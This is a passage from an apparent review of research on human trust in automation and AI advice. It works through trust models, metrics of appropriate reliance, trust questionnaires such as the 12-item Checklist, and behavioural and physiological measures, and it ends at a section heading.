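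If people decide this way, someone can have perfectly calibrated trust and still rely on a system too little. Suppose a clerk correctly believes that a system is right 90% of the time, but thinks she is right 95% of the time when she is actually right only 70% of the time. She will do the work herself and make three times as many errors as the system would. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation was based on the participants' own performance, so it performed exactly as well as they did, yet they had more confidence in themselves. A later experiment with a higher level of automation did not reproduce this finding, so it is less clear how widely it applies.

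### Which factors matter most

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, shaped by factors such as personality and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and the difficulty of the task. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. A driver might be wary of automation in general, trust a lane-keeping system more on an empty motorway than in roadworks, and trust it less everywhere after it drifts across a line. Calibration has to come mostly through learned trust, since a person's disposition forms before they encounter the system.

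In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, Schaefer and colleagues (2016) pooled 30 studies that compared groups or conditions and 16 that reported correlations to estimate how much each kind of factor matters. The average difference in trust was 0.48 standard deviations and the average correlation was 0.34, both of which they class as medium. Properties of the automation had an average effect of 0.53 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.41, while characteristics of the person had an average effect of 0.49 and a correlation of 0.16. The two kinds of factor look about equally important in the comparisons, but in the correlations the automation accounts for roughly 17% of the variation in trust and the person for under 3%. These averages cover very different factors, so they are only a rough guide. There were too few studies of the environment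 to calculate an effect.

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 65 articles specifically about AI. Characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust to a statistically significant degree, so the effects are unlikely to be due to chance, though they may be small. The significant factors included the system's reliability, but also how humanlike it seemed, which need not reflect how well it works. In a 2021 talk, co-author Peter Hancock called rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare", with context among the most neglected topics, and warned that designers could use the findings to increase trust even in malevolent systems. The meta-analysis was already in press in 2021, so it includes no studies of ChatGPT or its successors.

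### Trust as a running count

None of these theories says how much one error should lower a person's trust. Most studies can't say either, because they measure trust once, at the end of an experiment, and Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025) complain that much of the field still treats trust as static. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple model of how it changes with each success or failure. They represent trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust) whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The model's prediction is the mean of this curve:

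trust = a / (a + b)

Every success adds a fixed amount s to a, and every failure adds a fixed amount f to b. The starting values of a and b reflect what the person expected before using the system. For most people Guo and Yang studied, f was larger than s. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) and other experiments also found that failures changed trust more than successes did.

Suppose a person starts with a = 6 and b = 4, and let s = 1 and f = 3, so a failure counts three times as much as a success.

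| Event | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Eight successes | 14 | 4 | 0.78 |
| One failure | 14 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Eleven more successes | 25 | 7 | 0.78 |

One failure wipes out more than half of what eight successes had gained, and it takes eleven more to make up the loss. (Ten would leave trust just short of its earlier level.)

The model also gives the level at which trust eventually settles. If a system is right with probability p, then after n outputs the person has seen about pn successes and (1 − p)n failures, and trust is about

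(a + pns) / (a + b + pns + (1 − p)nf)

where a and b are the starting values. As n grows, these become negligible beside the other terms. Dropping them and dividing top and bottom by n gives

long-run trust = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

For a system that is right 90% of the time, long-run trust is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. More experience will not raise this person's trust to 0.90. For trust to settle there, the system would have to be right about 96% of the time. If s and f were equal, they would cancel, and long-run trust would equal p. In this model, anyone who weights failures more heavily than successes ends up with lasting undertrust.

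That conclusion needs care because a trust rating of 0.75 may not mean that the person expects the system to be right 75% of the time, and the participants whose data Guo and Yang used rated the system's reliability separately. Someone might also weight failures heavily because their consequences are larger. But in Mayer and colleagues' theory, the stakes are part of perceived risk, so a person who also let them lower trust would be counting them twice.

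The model also assumes that people notice every failure. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong and its user, with the same weights as before, notices only three of those errors. The user then counts 97 successes and three failures, so long-run trust is 97 / (97 + 9), or 0.92. If the user notices only one error, it is 0.97. Even someone who reacts strongly to errors can therefore overtrust a system whose errors are hard to see.

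The model also omits the decision to stop using a system. Suppose the person in the table used the system for the first eight outputs as a trial, and after that relied on it only while trust exceeded a self-confidence of 0.70. The single failure would then make the person stop using the system. Trust would stay at 0.67, because the person would never see the eleven successes needed to restore it.

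### How well the models predict ratings

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who had controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. They had help from an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang fitted the model to the other 38 people, then adjusted it using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical (root mean square) error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's statistical model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model designed for people supervising robots.

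This is a good result, though the comparison somewhat favours the Beta model. OPTIMo normally also uses people's behaviour, such as stepping in to correct the robot, but Guo and Yang removed this so that all three models had the same information. The Beta model also depends on regular trust ratings, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received only one in every 25. Since most people's trust levelled off after the early trials, it would have been useful to compare the models with simply repeating each person's last rating.

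The model also fits some people much better than others. Guo and Yang call the people it fits well "Bayesian decision makers". The trust of "oscillators" swung in ways the detector's record didn't explain, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout. Averaging the error across people hides these differences, which matter if a robot uses the model to respond to its own user's trust.

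Other work covers some of what the model leaves out. The model treats all failures alike, but Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant one. It also predicts trust but not use. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models how an operator's preference shifts between automatic and manual control over a series of decisions. Katherine Williams's *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction* models trust and self-confidence together. People also learn about systems from each other. *TIP* (2023) models trust in teams of several people and robots, and found very little earlier research on such teams.

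Guo and Yang assume that a system's ability never changes, which is probably their model's most serious limitation for current AI. The model weights old and new experiences equally, so each new experience changes trust less the longer someone uses a system. At the start of the worked example, a failure would lower trust by 0.14. After 100 outputs at 90% accuracy, trust is 0.74 and another failure would lower it by less than 0.02. If the developer then fixed every fault, the user would need to see 210 successes in a row before trust reached 0.90.

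Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, use a model of memory that avoids this problem. It stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. It then forms expectations by averaging past outcomes, with more weight on those that are recent, frequent or from similar situations. They applied it to an experiment in which people searched images with help from either an automated assistant, which was instant but only 70% reliable, or a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to people's ratings. Both models can therefore reproduce how people rate a system whose reliability stays the same. They differ when a system changes after long use, because old errors fade in the memory model but not in the Beta model.

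## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

Models of trust predict how much people will trust or use an AI system, but not whether they will follow it in the right cases. This is hard to measure because someone whose final answer matches the AI's might have given the same answer without it.

### Answering twice

Researchers usually avoid this problem by having participants answer a question alone, then give a final answer after seeing the AI's. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) traces this design to research on how people take advice from each other, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, hears from an "advisor" and then decides.

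Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the two answers to define two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with the person wrong at first and the AI right in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with the person right at first and the AI wrong in which the person holds firm.

Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because a person who then keeps their answer could be relying on the AI or on their own judgment. Someone who relied perfectly would score 1 on both rates. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this in practice, partly because some of an AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could learn.

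Suppose a trainee pharmacist answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether two medicines are safe together, before and after seeing an AI's answers.

| First answers | Cases | What the trainee does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | Keeps her answer | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | Switches in 11 | 11 |
| Only the trainee right | 12 | Holds firm in 9 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
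| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Her relative AI reliance is 11/22, or 0.50, and her relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 0.75. The advice helped, since she would have got 70 right alone, but she would have got 80 right by following the AI every time. With perfect discrimination she would have got 92, which is every case where she or the AI started with the right answer.

According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person can outperform the AI alone only by correcting more of its wrong answers than they reject of its right ones. The trainee corrected 9 wrong answers but rejected 11 right ones, so she got two fewer cases right than the AI. If she still corrected 9, she would need to switch to the AI's answer in at least 14 of the 22 cases where it was right and she first disagreed.

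### Why agreement rates mislead

A simpler and common measure is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, but it doesn't show whether they switched to the AI's answer in the right cases. The trainee looks perfectly calibrated by this measure because she agrees with the AI in 80 cases out of 100 and the AI is right 80% of the time. She had already given the AI's answer in 66 of those 80 cases and switched to it in the other 14. Depending on which 14 answers she switched, she could have finished with anything from 60 to 84 right.

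The range can be wider when researchers don't record a first answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person's final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The range is widest when the rate of following equals the AI's accuracy, so the agreement rate that looks best is also the least informative.

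Counting right and wrong advice separately helps somewhat but can still mislead. The trainee ends up with the AI's answer in 69 of the 80 cases where it is right, or 86%, though she switched in only half of the cases where she needed its help. She also ends up with its answer in 11 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, but that count overstates her overreliance, because in 8 of those cases she had made the same mistake on her own. Schemmer and colleagues think it is ethically worse for an AI's advice to lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis than for it to fail to correct a mistaken one.

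For numerical estimates, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which Eckhardt and colleagues give as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 20, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice measures how far the person moved toward the AI's estimate, but not whether they should have.

### Average accuracy and discrimination

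If the trainee knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 70%, her best policy is to always follow the AI, which gets her to 80. She can gain the other 12 only if she can tell which answers to accept. Following the AI the right number of times is not enough. If she could always tell who was right, she would follow it in 22 of the 34 disagreements. If she picked 22 at random instead, she would average about 76 right, below her actual score.

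The two rates also give a rough test of whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who can't will switch about equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, so the two rates will add up to about 1. The trainee's add up to 1.25, so she can tell the difference to some extent.

This test supports a different interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% to mean that people were good at spotting wrong advice. But participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where only the AI was right and in 28% of the cases where only their first answer was right. They seem to have been reluctant to switch and barely able to tell when they should.

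A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 39%, while their relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69%. Seeing these words may therefore have improved discrimination a little, though the difference in AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The explanations had no measurable effect on how much people said they trusted the AI. Across both groups, people who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, which is consistent with trust affecting how often people switch but not how well they choose.

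*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only showed which features mattered. But people who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, meaning they more often gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong.

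A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If most of the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow more of it will tend to raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they increased adherence to the AI by a similar amount whether its advice was correct or not, so there was no evidence that they helped people tell the difference.

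### What answering first changes

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. It finds three competing definitions of appropriate reliance and no agreed metric. Participants answered before seeing the AI's advice in 20 of the studies, and were novices in 20.

Asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice, because they have already thought about the question and may be anchored to what they said. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why their participants switched so rarely. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to show people the question and the advice together, since many real decisions don't include a separate human judgement beforehand. This is more realistic, but researchers can't tell whether the AI changed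 anyone's mind. Asking for a first answer seems more useful for studying whether people can tell good advice from bad, and showing the advice from the start for predicting what will happen in an office where the recommendation is already on the screen.

### Two ways to lose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When people assisted by an AI do worse than the AI alone, it seems they should have followed it more. Yet researchers often find that most errors in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance. The usual definition also judges each decision by its outcome. But if an AI answers 95% of a certain kind of question correctly and the person has no better source, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

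Guo and colleagues instead define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. The trainee's is 14/34, or 41%. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the better of always following the AI and always following oneself.
- The *benchmark* is what a perfectly rational person would score with the same information.
- The third is what that rational person would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

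The gap between the benchmark and the third score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. The gap between the third score and the real one is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, to put different experiments on one scale.)

The trainee's baseline is 80. If the questions contained enough information to identify every right answer, the benchmark would be 92. Her best possible score with only 14 switches would be 84. Her reliance loss would then be 8 and her discrimination loss 6.

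But questions rarely contain that much information. Suppose she could know only that the AI is right in 18 of the 21 disagreements about adults' medicines and in 4 of the 13 about children's. A rational person with that information would take the AI's answer on adults' medicines and keep their own on children's, scoring 58 + 18 + 9 = 85. If they could switch to its answer only 14 times, they would make all 14 switches on adults' medicines and average 80.

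| | Every right answer identifiable | Only the kind of medicine known |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 80 |
| Benchmark | 92 | 85 |
| Best score with 14 switches | 84 | 80 |
| Trainee's score | 78 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 8 | 5 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 | 2 |

The same behaviour can therefore produce quite different losses depending on what the person could have known. In their reanalyses of three earlier experiments, Guo and colleagues mostly use something like the first column. They treat the observed results as if a rational person could have known them, which overstates what was achievable. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together instead, which is closer to the second column.

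Guo and colleagues examine a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admissions test with help from an AI of similar ability. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations hadn't improved results because they made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues confirm that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but find that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that's right, telling people how accurate the AI is would not have helped much, and they needed help spotting the questions it was likely to get wrong.

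In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained almost nothing by overruling it. The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. This is some evidence that answering first changes how often people follow advice without making them better at judging it.

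The framework has limits, which Guo and colleagues mostly acknowledge. It assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't cover someone who settles on a number in between. Discrimination loss also combines two errors, misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself. Someone who overrates their own answers, as Lee and Moray's operators may sometimes have, needs different help from someone who overrates the AI's.

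### Experiments that leave out the question

A researcher who reports that people over-relied on an AI implies that those people could have decided better. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that this makes sense only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision in principle. Participants need to know their options, how the researcher will score the results, and how the advice relates to the truth.

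In one of their examples, people use an AI to decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. A participant who books gains $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. A participant who doesn't book loses $0.50 if it is on time and gains $0.80 if it is late. If the chance of a delay is p, the average payoffs are

booking: 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p

not booking: −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = −0.5 + 1.3p

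These are equal when p is about 0.36, so a participant should turn down a flight with a 40% chance of delay, even though it will probably be on time. Someone who didn't know the payoffs might reasonably book it, and the researcher would record a mistake.

Participants also need to know how common delays are, unless the AI tells them the probability of a delay directly. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its predictions of delay will be right 80% of the time. If only one in five is late, they will be right half the time. People who know only that the AI is "80% accurate" can't tell how often its predictions of delay are right.

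Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021 and found that their standard applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition, and 3 of those 10 did not do so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, researchers judged participants' answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay.

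Schemmer and colleagues' study was not in this sample, but it has a related problem. They paid participants for each correct answer, so the goal was clear, but they didn't tell them how accurate the AI was. The AI's accuracy on the task was normally 86%, but they selected reviews so that it was right only half the time. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own. Schemmer and colleagues describe the low rate of switching to the AI's answer as severe under-reliance, but people who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best never to switch.

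Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that access to an AI raised people's accuracy, even if the participants had too little information for anyone to call their decisions biased. They use the rational decision as a benchmark for what people actually do, without assuming that people are rational.

### Decisions without a right answer

All these measures require someone to establish which answer was right, or at least how good each outcome was. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration depends on three assumptions that often fail outside the laboratory: that there is a right answer someone can know, that the benchmark for judging the AI does not change, and that the question's aims and options are already settled. Decision theorists call problems that meet these assumptions "small worlds". Benk and Sokol point out that Leonard Savage, whose theory of expected utility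 underlies the work of Guo and Hullman, thought it ridiculous to apply that theory to large worlds.

They also think that studies of calibration start too late in the decision. Instead of asking the tool which path to take, the hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. Before choosing among these strategies, the hiker had to decide what mattered, such as speed or shelter. Researchers who show people a recommendation and ask whether they accept it have already made both choices for them.

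Benk and Sokol anticipate the objection that the hiker's problem was just badly specified. If the payoffs had included the risk of injury, a tool that used only distance would have scored badly, and Guo and colleagues' framework could have measured the loss from following it. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only once the decision problem is settled, and somebody has to think of shelter before they can include it in the payoffs.

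The reply seems stronger than Benk and Sokol acknowledge. Researchers can judge a decision by the probabilities available at the time, so it doesn't matter that the outcome, such as whether a flight will be late, isn't known in advance. Differences in values aren't necessarily an obstacle either. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers could first find out what people value in a setting, then use those values to score decisions in a later experiment.

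This stops working when the advice changes the values. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot whether to leave a well-paid job and train as a nurse. At first she cares most about her income, but after a long conversation she cares more about helping people, and she leaves. The advice was bad by her first standard and good by her second, and researchers could not tell from more outcome data which standard to use. Benk and Sokol are right that in such cases there is nothing stable to calibrate trust against. Researchers can still study how people choose advisers for these questions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) does this by varying whether AI advisers match people's own decisions and values. But agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy, especially since people may look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, as the same paper notes.

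Williams measures appropriate reliance on legal AI by how often lawyers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, for a given tool and task. These rates work well for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a cited case exists, but less well for questions such as which argument a brief should lead with. Competent lawyers may disagree about that, and the outcome of one trial won't settle it. Much professional work involves both kinds of question.

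## Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals as measures of trust

The measures in the previous section record what people do with an AI's advice, but trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) identified 16 kinds of self-report measure in earlier research, along with nine behavioural and four physiological ones. Most often, researchers had written their own questions, typically a single one about how much the person trusted the system. Among published questionnaires, one 12-item scale was by far the most popular.

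### The 12-item Checklist

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed this scale, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published it in a journal in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, that the respondent is wary of it or that its actions will do harm. The other seven are positive, for example that the system is dependable or that the respondent is confident in it. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings (so a 2 counts as a 6) and average all 12.

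Jian and colleagues based their questionnaire on how people use words, whereas earlier ones had come from theories of trust. They had 120 people rate how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people then compared the 30 most relevant words in pairs, and the researchers wrote one statement for each cluster of similar words. The statement that the system is reliable represents a cluster that includes "honesty", "promise" and even "love".

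In studies by Jian and colleagues, words that participants linked strongly to trust were almost always ones rated as the opposite of distrust. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was −0.95 for automated systems, where −1 would be perfect opposition. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension. But participants rated words rather than a machine, and different people did the ratings for trust and for distrust. Someone can love and hate the same job even though the words are opposites, and these ratings don't show whether a person can likewise both trust and distrust the same system. Nobody in these studies used the finished scale to rate a system. Jian and colleagues called it "proposed" and wanted further experiments to validate it.

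Many researchers used it anyway. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, and their own study showed that it skews answers towards the positive end. This may be partly because all five statements expressing suspicion come first, and people who have just declined to call a system deceptive may view it more favourably when they reach the positive statements.

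A bias like this does little harm when a researcher compares two groups who filled in the same form. It matters more for calibration, because it can make people look as if they overtrust a system when they don't. Even an unbiased score would be hard to compare with a system's performance, since a 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Schaefer's scale for robots is easier to compare with performance, because respondents estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will do various things.

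### One attitude or two

A questionnaire's factor structure is the number of underlying attitudes ("factors") that best explains the pattern of answers, and which items reflect each one. If a single attitude lay behind all 12 ratings, the distrust items, once reverse-scored, would correlate about as strongly with the trust items as with each other. If they correlate more strongly with each other, a model with two factors will fit better.

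Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested both models on 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car, with one AI performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said that the sky was brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants rated each AI on the Checklist.

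| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

RMSEA and SRMR measure how far a model's predictions are from the observed relationships between items, and CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. The one-factor model missed the target on all three. The two-factor model met the targets for CFI and SRMR but missed the RMSEA target by a wide margin, so it fits better than the one-factor model but not especially well.

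Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 for words. Some of that correlation came from the difference between the good and bad AIs, since almost anyone would trust the bad ones less and distrust them more. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a correlation of about −0.5 among people who watched the same video.

McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, seem to conclude the opposite, that the Checklist is valid and its single total is usable. In two studies of 270 people each, participants read about AI systems such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. Totals were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for systems described as performing well than for those described as performing badly. The difference was about as large when the descriptions varied the system's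 integrity instead.

But McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, made up of nearly the same items as those Scharowski and colleagues found. The two teams disagree mainly about whether to use a total score. Scharowski and colleagues rejected it because a one-factor model fitted badly. McGrath and colleagues didn't report testing a one-factor model, and kept the total because the 12 items were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha = 0.94).

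Alpha is weak evidence for this purpose. As Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, explain, it assumes that a scale has a single factor and tends to rise as a scale gets longer. For k items with an average correlation of r, standardised alpha is

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose a 12-item questionnaire has five questions about music and seven about football. Questions on the same subject correlate at 0.7, and questions on different subjects don't correlate at all. Of the 66 possible pairs of questions, 31 are on the same subject, so the average correlation, r, is 31 × 0.7 / 66, or 0.33, and alpha is 0.85. That is above the 0.8 that Razin and Feigh recommend for an established scale, even though the questionnaire measures two unrelated things.

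Neither study settles whether distrust is a separate attitude. The Checklist's distrust items are all negative statements and its trust items are all positive. Some people agree with most statements, and others misread negative ones. Both teams acknowledge that these tendencies could produce two factors even if there were only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues still favour two attitudes, partly because theorists have linked trust to hope and confidence but distrust to fear and cynicism. In their data, positive feelings were moderately related to trust (0.41) but only weakly to distrust (−0.17).

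If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, a single overall score can hide important differences. Someone who has barely used a chatbot might average 3 on the trust items and 2 on the distrust items. An experienced user who is happy to have it write poems but checks every reference it gives might average 5 and 4.8. Both would get an overall score of 4.25.

Older studies that used the total to compare a good system with a bad one probably reached the right conclusion. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, bad performance lowered trust by more than two points and raised distrust by more than two, so the difference would have been obvious in the total. Studies that found little change in the total are more doubtful. A warning label, for example, might make users warier without making them less confident, and the total would understate its effect. Researchers who kept the answers to each item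 can average the first five and the last seven separately, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend.

McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version, in which people rate how confident they are in the AI, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people in total, it distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted people's intentions about as well as the full scale. All three items are positive, so the short version doesn't mix trust with distrust, but it can't measure distrust separately either. Its main advantage is speed, because modelling how trust changes requires ratings throughout a task, and researchers usually give the full Checklist only at the end of a task or a block of trials.

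### Scales for chatbots and health advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may find it hard to interpret a questionnaire item stating that the system behaves in an underhanded manner. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a 10-item scale for AI-generated health advice in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. Five items measure trust in a particular piece of advice, and five measure distrust. A language model, GPT-4.1, drafted 60 candidate items, which software and then ten experts cut down.

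In a test of the scale, 385 British adults read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a less urgent appointment and self-care. They then saw an AI's advice and chose again. Among the 146 who had initially disagreed with the AI, trust scores correlated at 0.35 with switching to its advice, compared with 0.24 for the Checklist and 0.07 for general propensity to trust technology. This suggests that specific questions predict behaviour better, though the margins of error for the first two figures overlap a good deal. Participants also filled in the scale after their final choice, so following the advice may have raised their ratings. Distrust scores correlated more weakly with switching (−0.19), so they may add little in practice.

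*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, introduces the PT-LLM-8, which measures what users believe about a language model's qualities rather than whether they trust it. In the study, 752 British users rated the model they used most on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. Their answers fitted a single factor. But few users can know how a company stores their data or whether it obeys the law, so the single factor may partly reflect a general impression that users applied to all eight questions.

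Many researchers adapt an existing scale instead of using a new one. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI use altered questionnaires, and note that researchers rarely check the altered version. Even changing "system" to "AI" could matter, because people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called. Scharowski and colleagues made this change themselves, but then tested the result. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which looks at altered versions of the Checklist, warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure. Dropping the distrust items is probably worse than changing a noun, since the remaining items give a different total even if nobody's attitude has changed.

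### What behaviour can reveal

Observing behaviour avoids the problems that questionnaires have with wording and memory. For an AI that gives advice, researchers can count how often people agree with it or, better, how often they switch to its answer after first giving a different one. If the advice is a number, they can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two.

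The weight of advice is an unreliable measure of trust when the advice is close to the first estimate. Suppose a driver expects a journey to take 40 minutes, then settles on 45 after seeing an AI's estimate. If the AI's estimate was 60 minutes, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. If it was 41, the weight is 5/1, or 5, but that doesn't mean the driver trusted the AI 20 times as much. If the advice matches the first estimate exactly, the calculation divides by zero.

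For systems that act on their own, researchers more often record how frequently people check on the system, take over from it or hand it a task they could have done themselves. Kohn and colleagues describe experiments in which checking carries a time penalty, such as 30 seconds, so that participants have a reason not to check everything.

Many things besides trust affect these behaviours. Busy people may leave a system running because they have no attention to spare, and bored people may check it for something to do. Operators are also reluctant to switch between automatic and manual control, so they may keep using a system for a while after they stop trusting it. Speed is especially ambiguous. Researchers have treated quick acceptance of advice as a sign of trust, but also slow reactions to emergencies, on the theory that the person had stopped paying attention. The evidence that slow reactions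 indicate trust is mixed. Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with a questionnaire, which helps show whether trust or something else changed the behaviour.

### What bodily signals can reveal

Physiological measures could in principle track trust from moment to moment without interrupting anyone. However, they record signals that may accompany trust, and each signal has other causes.

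| Measure | What it records | Supposed link to trust | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Sweating, usually on the hand | People are calmer with a system they trust | Excitement, anxiety, hard work |
| Eye tracking | Where people look, and for how long | People watch a trusted system less | The demands of other tasks, an interesting display |
| EEG | Electrical activity, through electrodes on the scalp | The brain responds when a system defies expectations | Surprise of any kind |
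| fNIRS | Blood oxygen in the brain, using near-infrared light | Some activity patterns accompany trust or suspicion | Other mental effort |

If a driver's palms sweat when an automated car brakes hard, the driver may have lost trust in the car, or may have seen a child run into the road. EEG could show that the driver did not expect the braking, but not whether the driver now trusts the car less. Experimenters can narrow down the explanation by varying the car's reliability while keeping the road and the workload the same. That would show that reliability affects the signal, but an unreliable car might change the signal by causing stress rather than by reducing trust.

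In their 2021 review, Kohn and colleagues recommended eye tracking as a supplement to other measures and advised against relying mainly on skin conductance or heart rate. They thought brain measures were promising for studying how trust works but not yet ready for routine use.

Eye tracking has the clearest connection to behaviour, since looking at a system is a way of checking it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that measured both eye movements and trust, using Lee and See's distinction between trust in a system's performance, process and purpose. People who trusted the automation's performance more looked at it less often, but trust in its process or purpose showed no such relationship. This makes sense, because believing that a system was built for a good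 reason is no reason to stop checking that it works. With only three experiments, though, the analysis could easily have missed a weak relationship. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who rarely look at a system will notice fewer of its faults.

### Why attitudes and behaviour come apart

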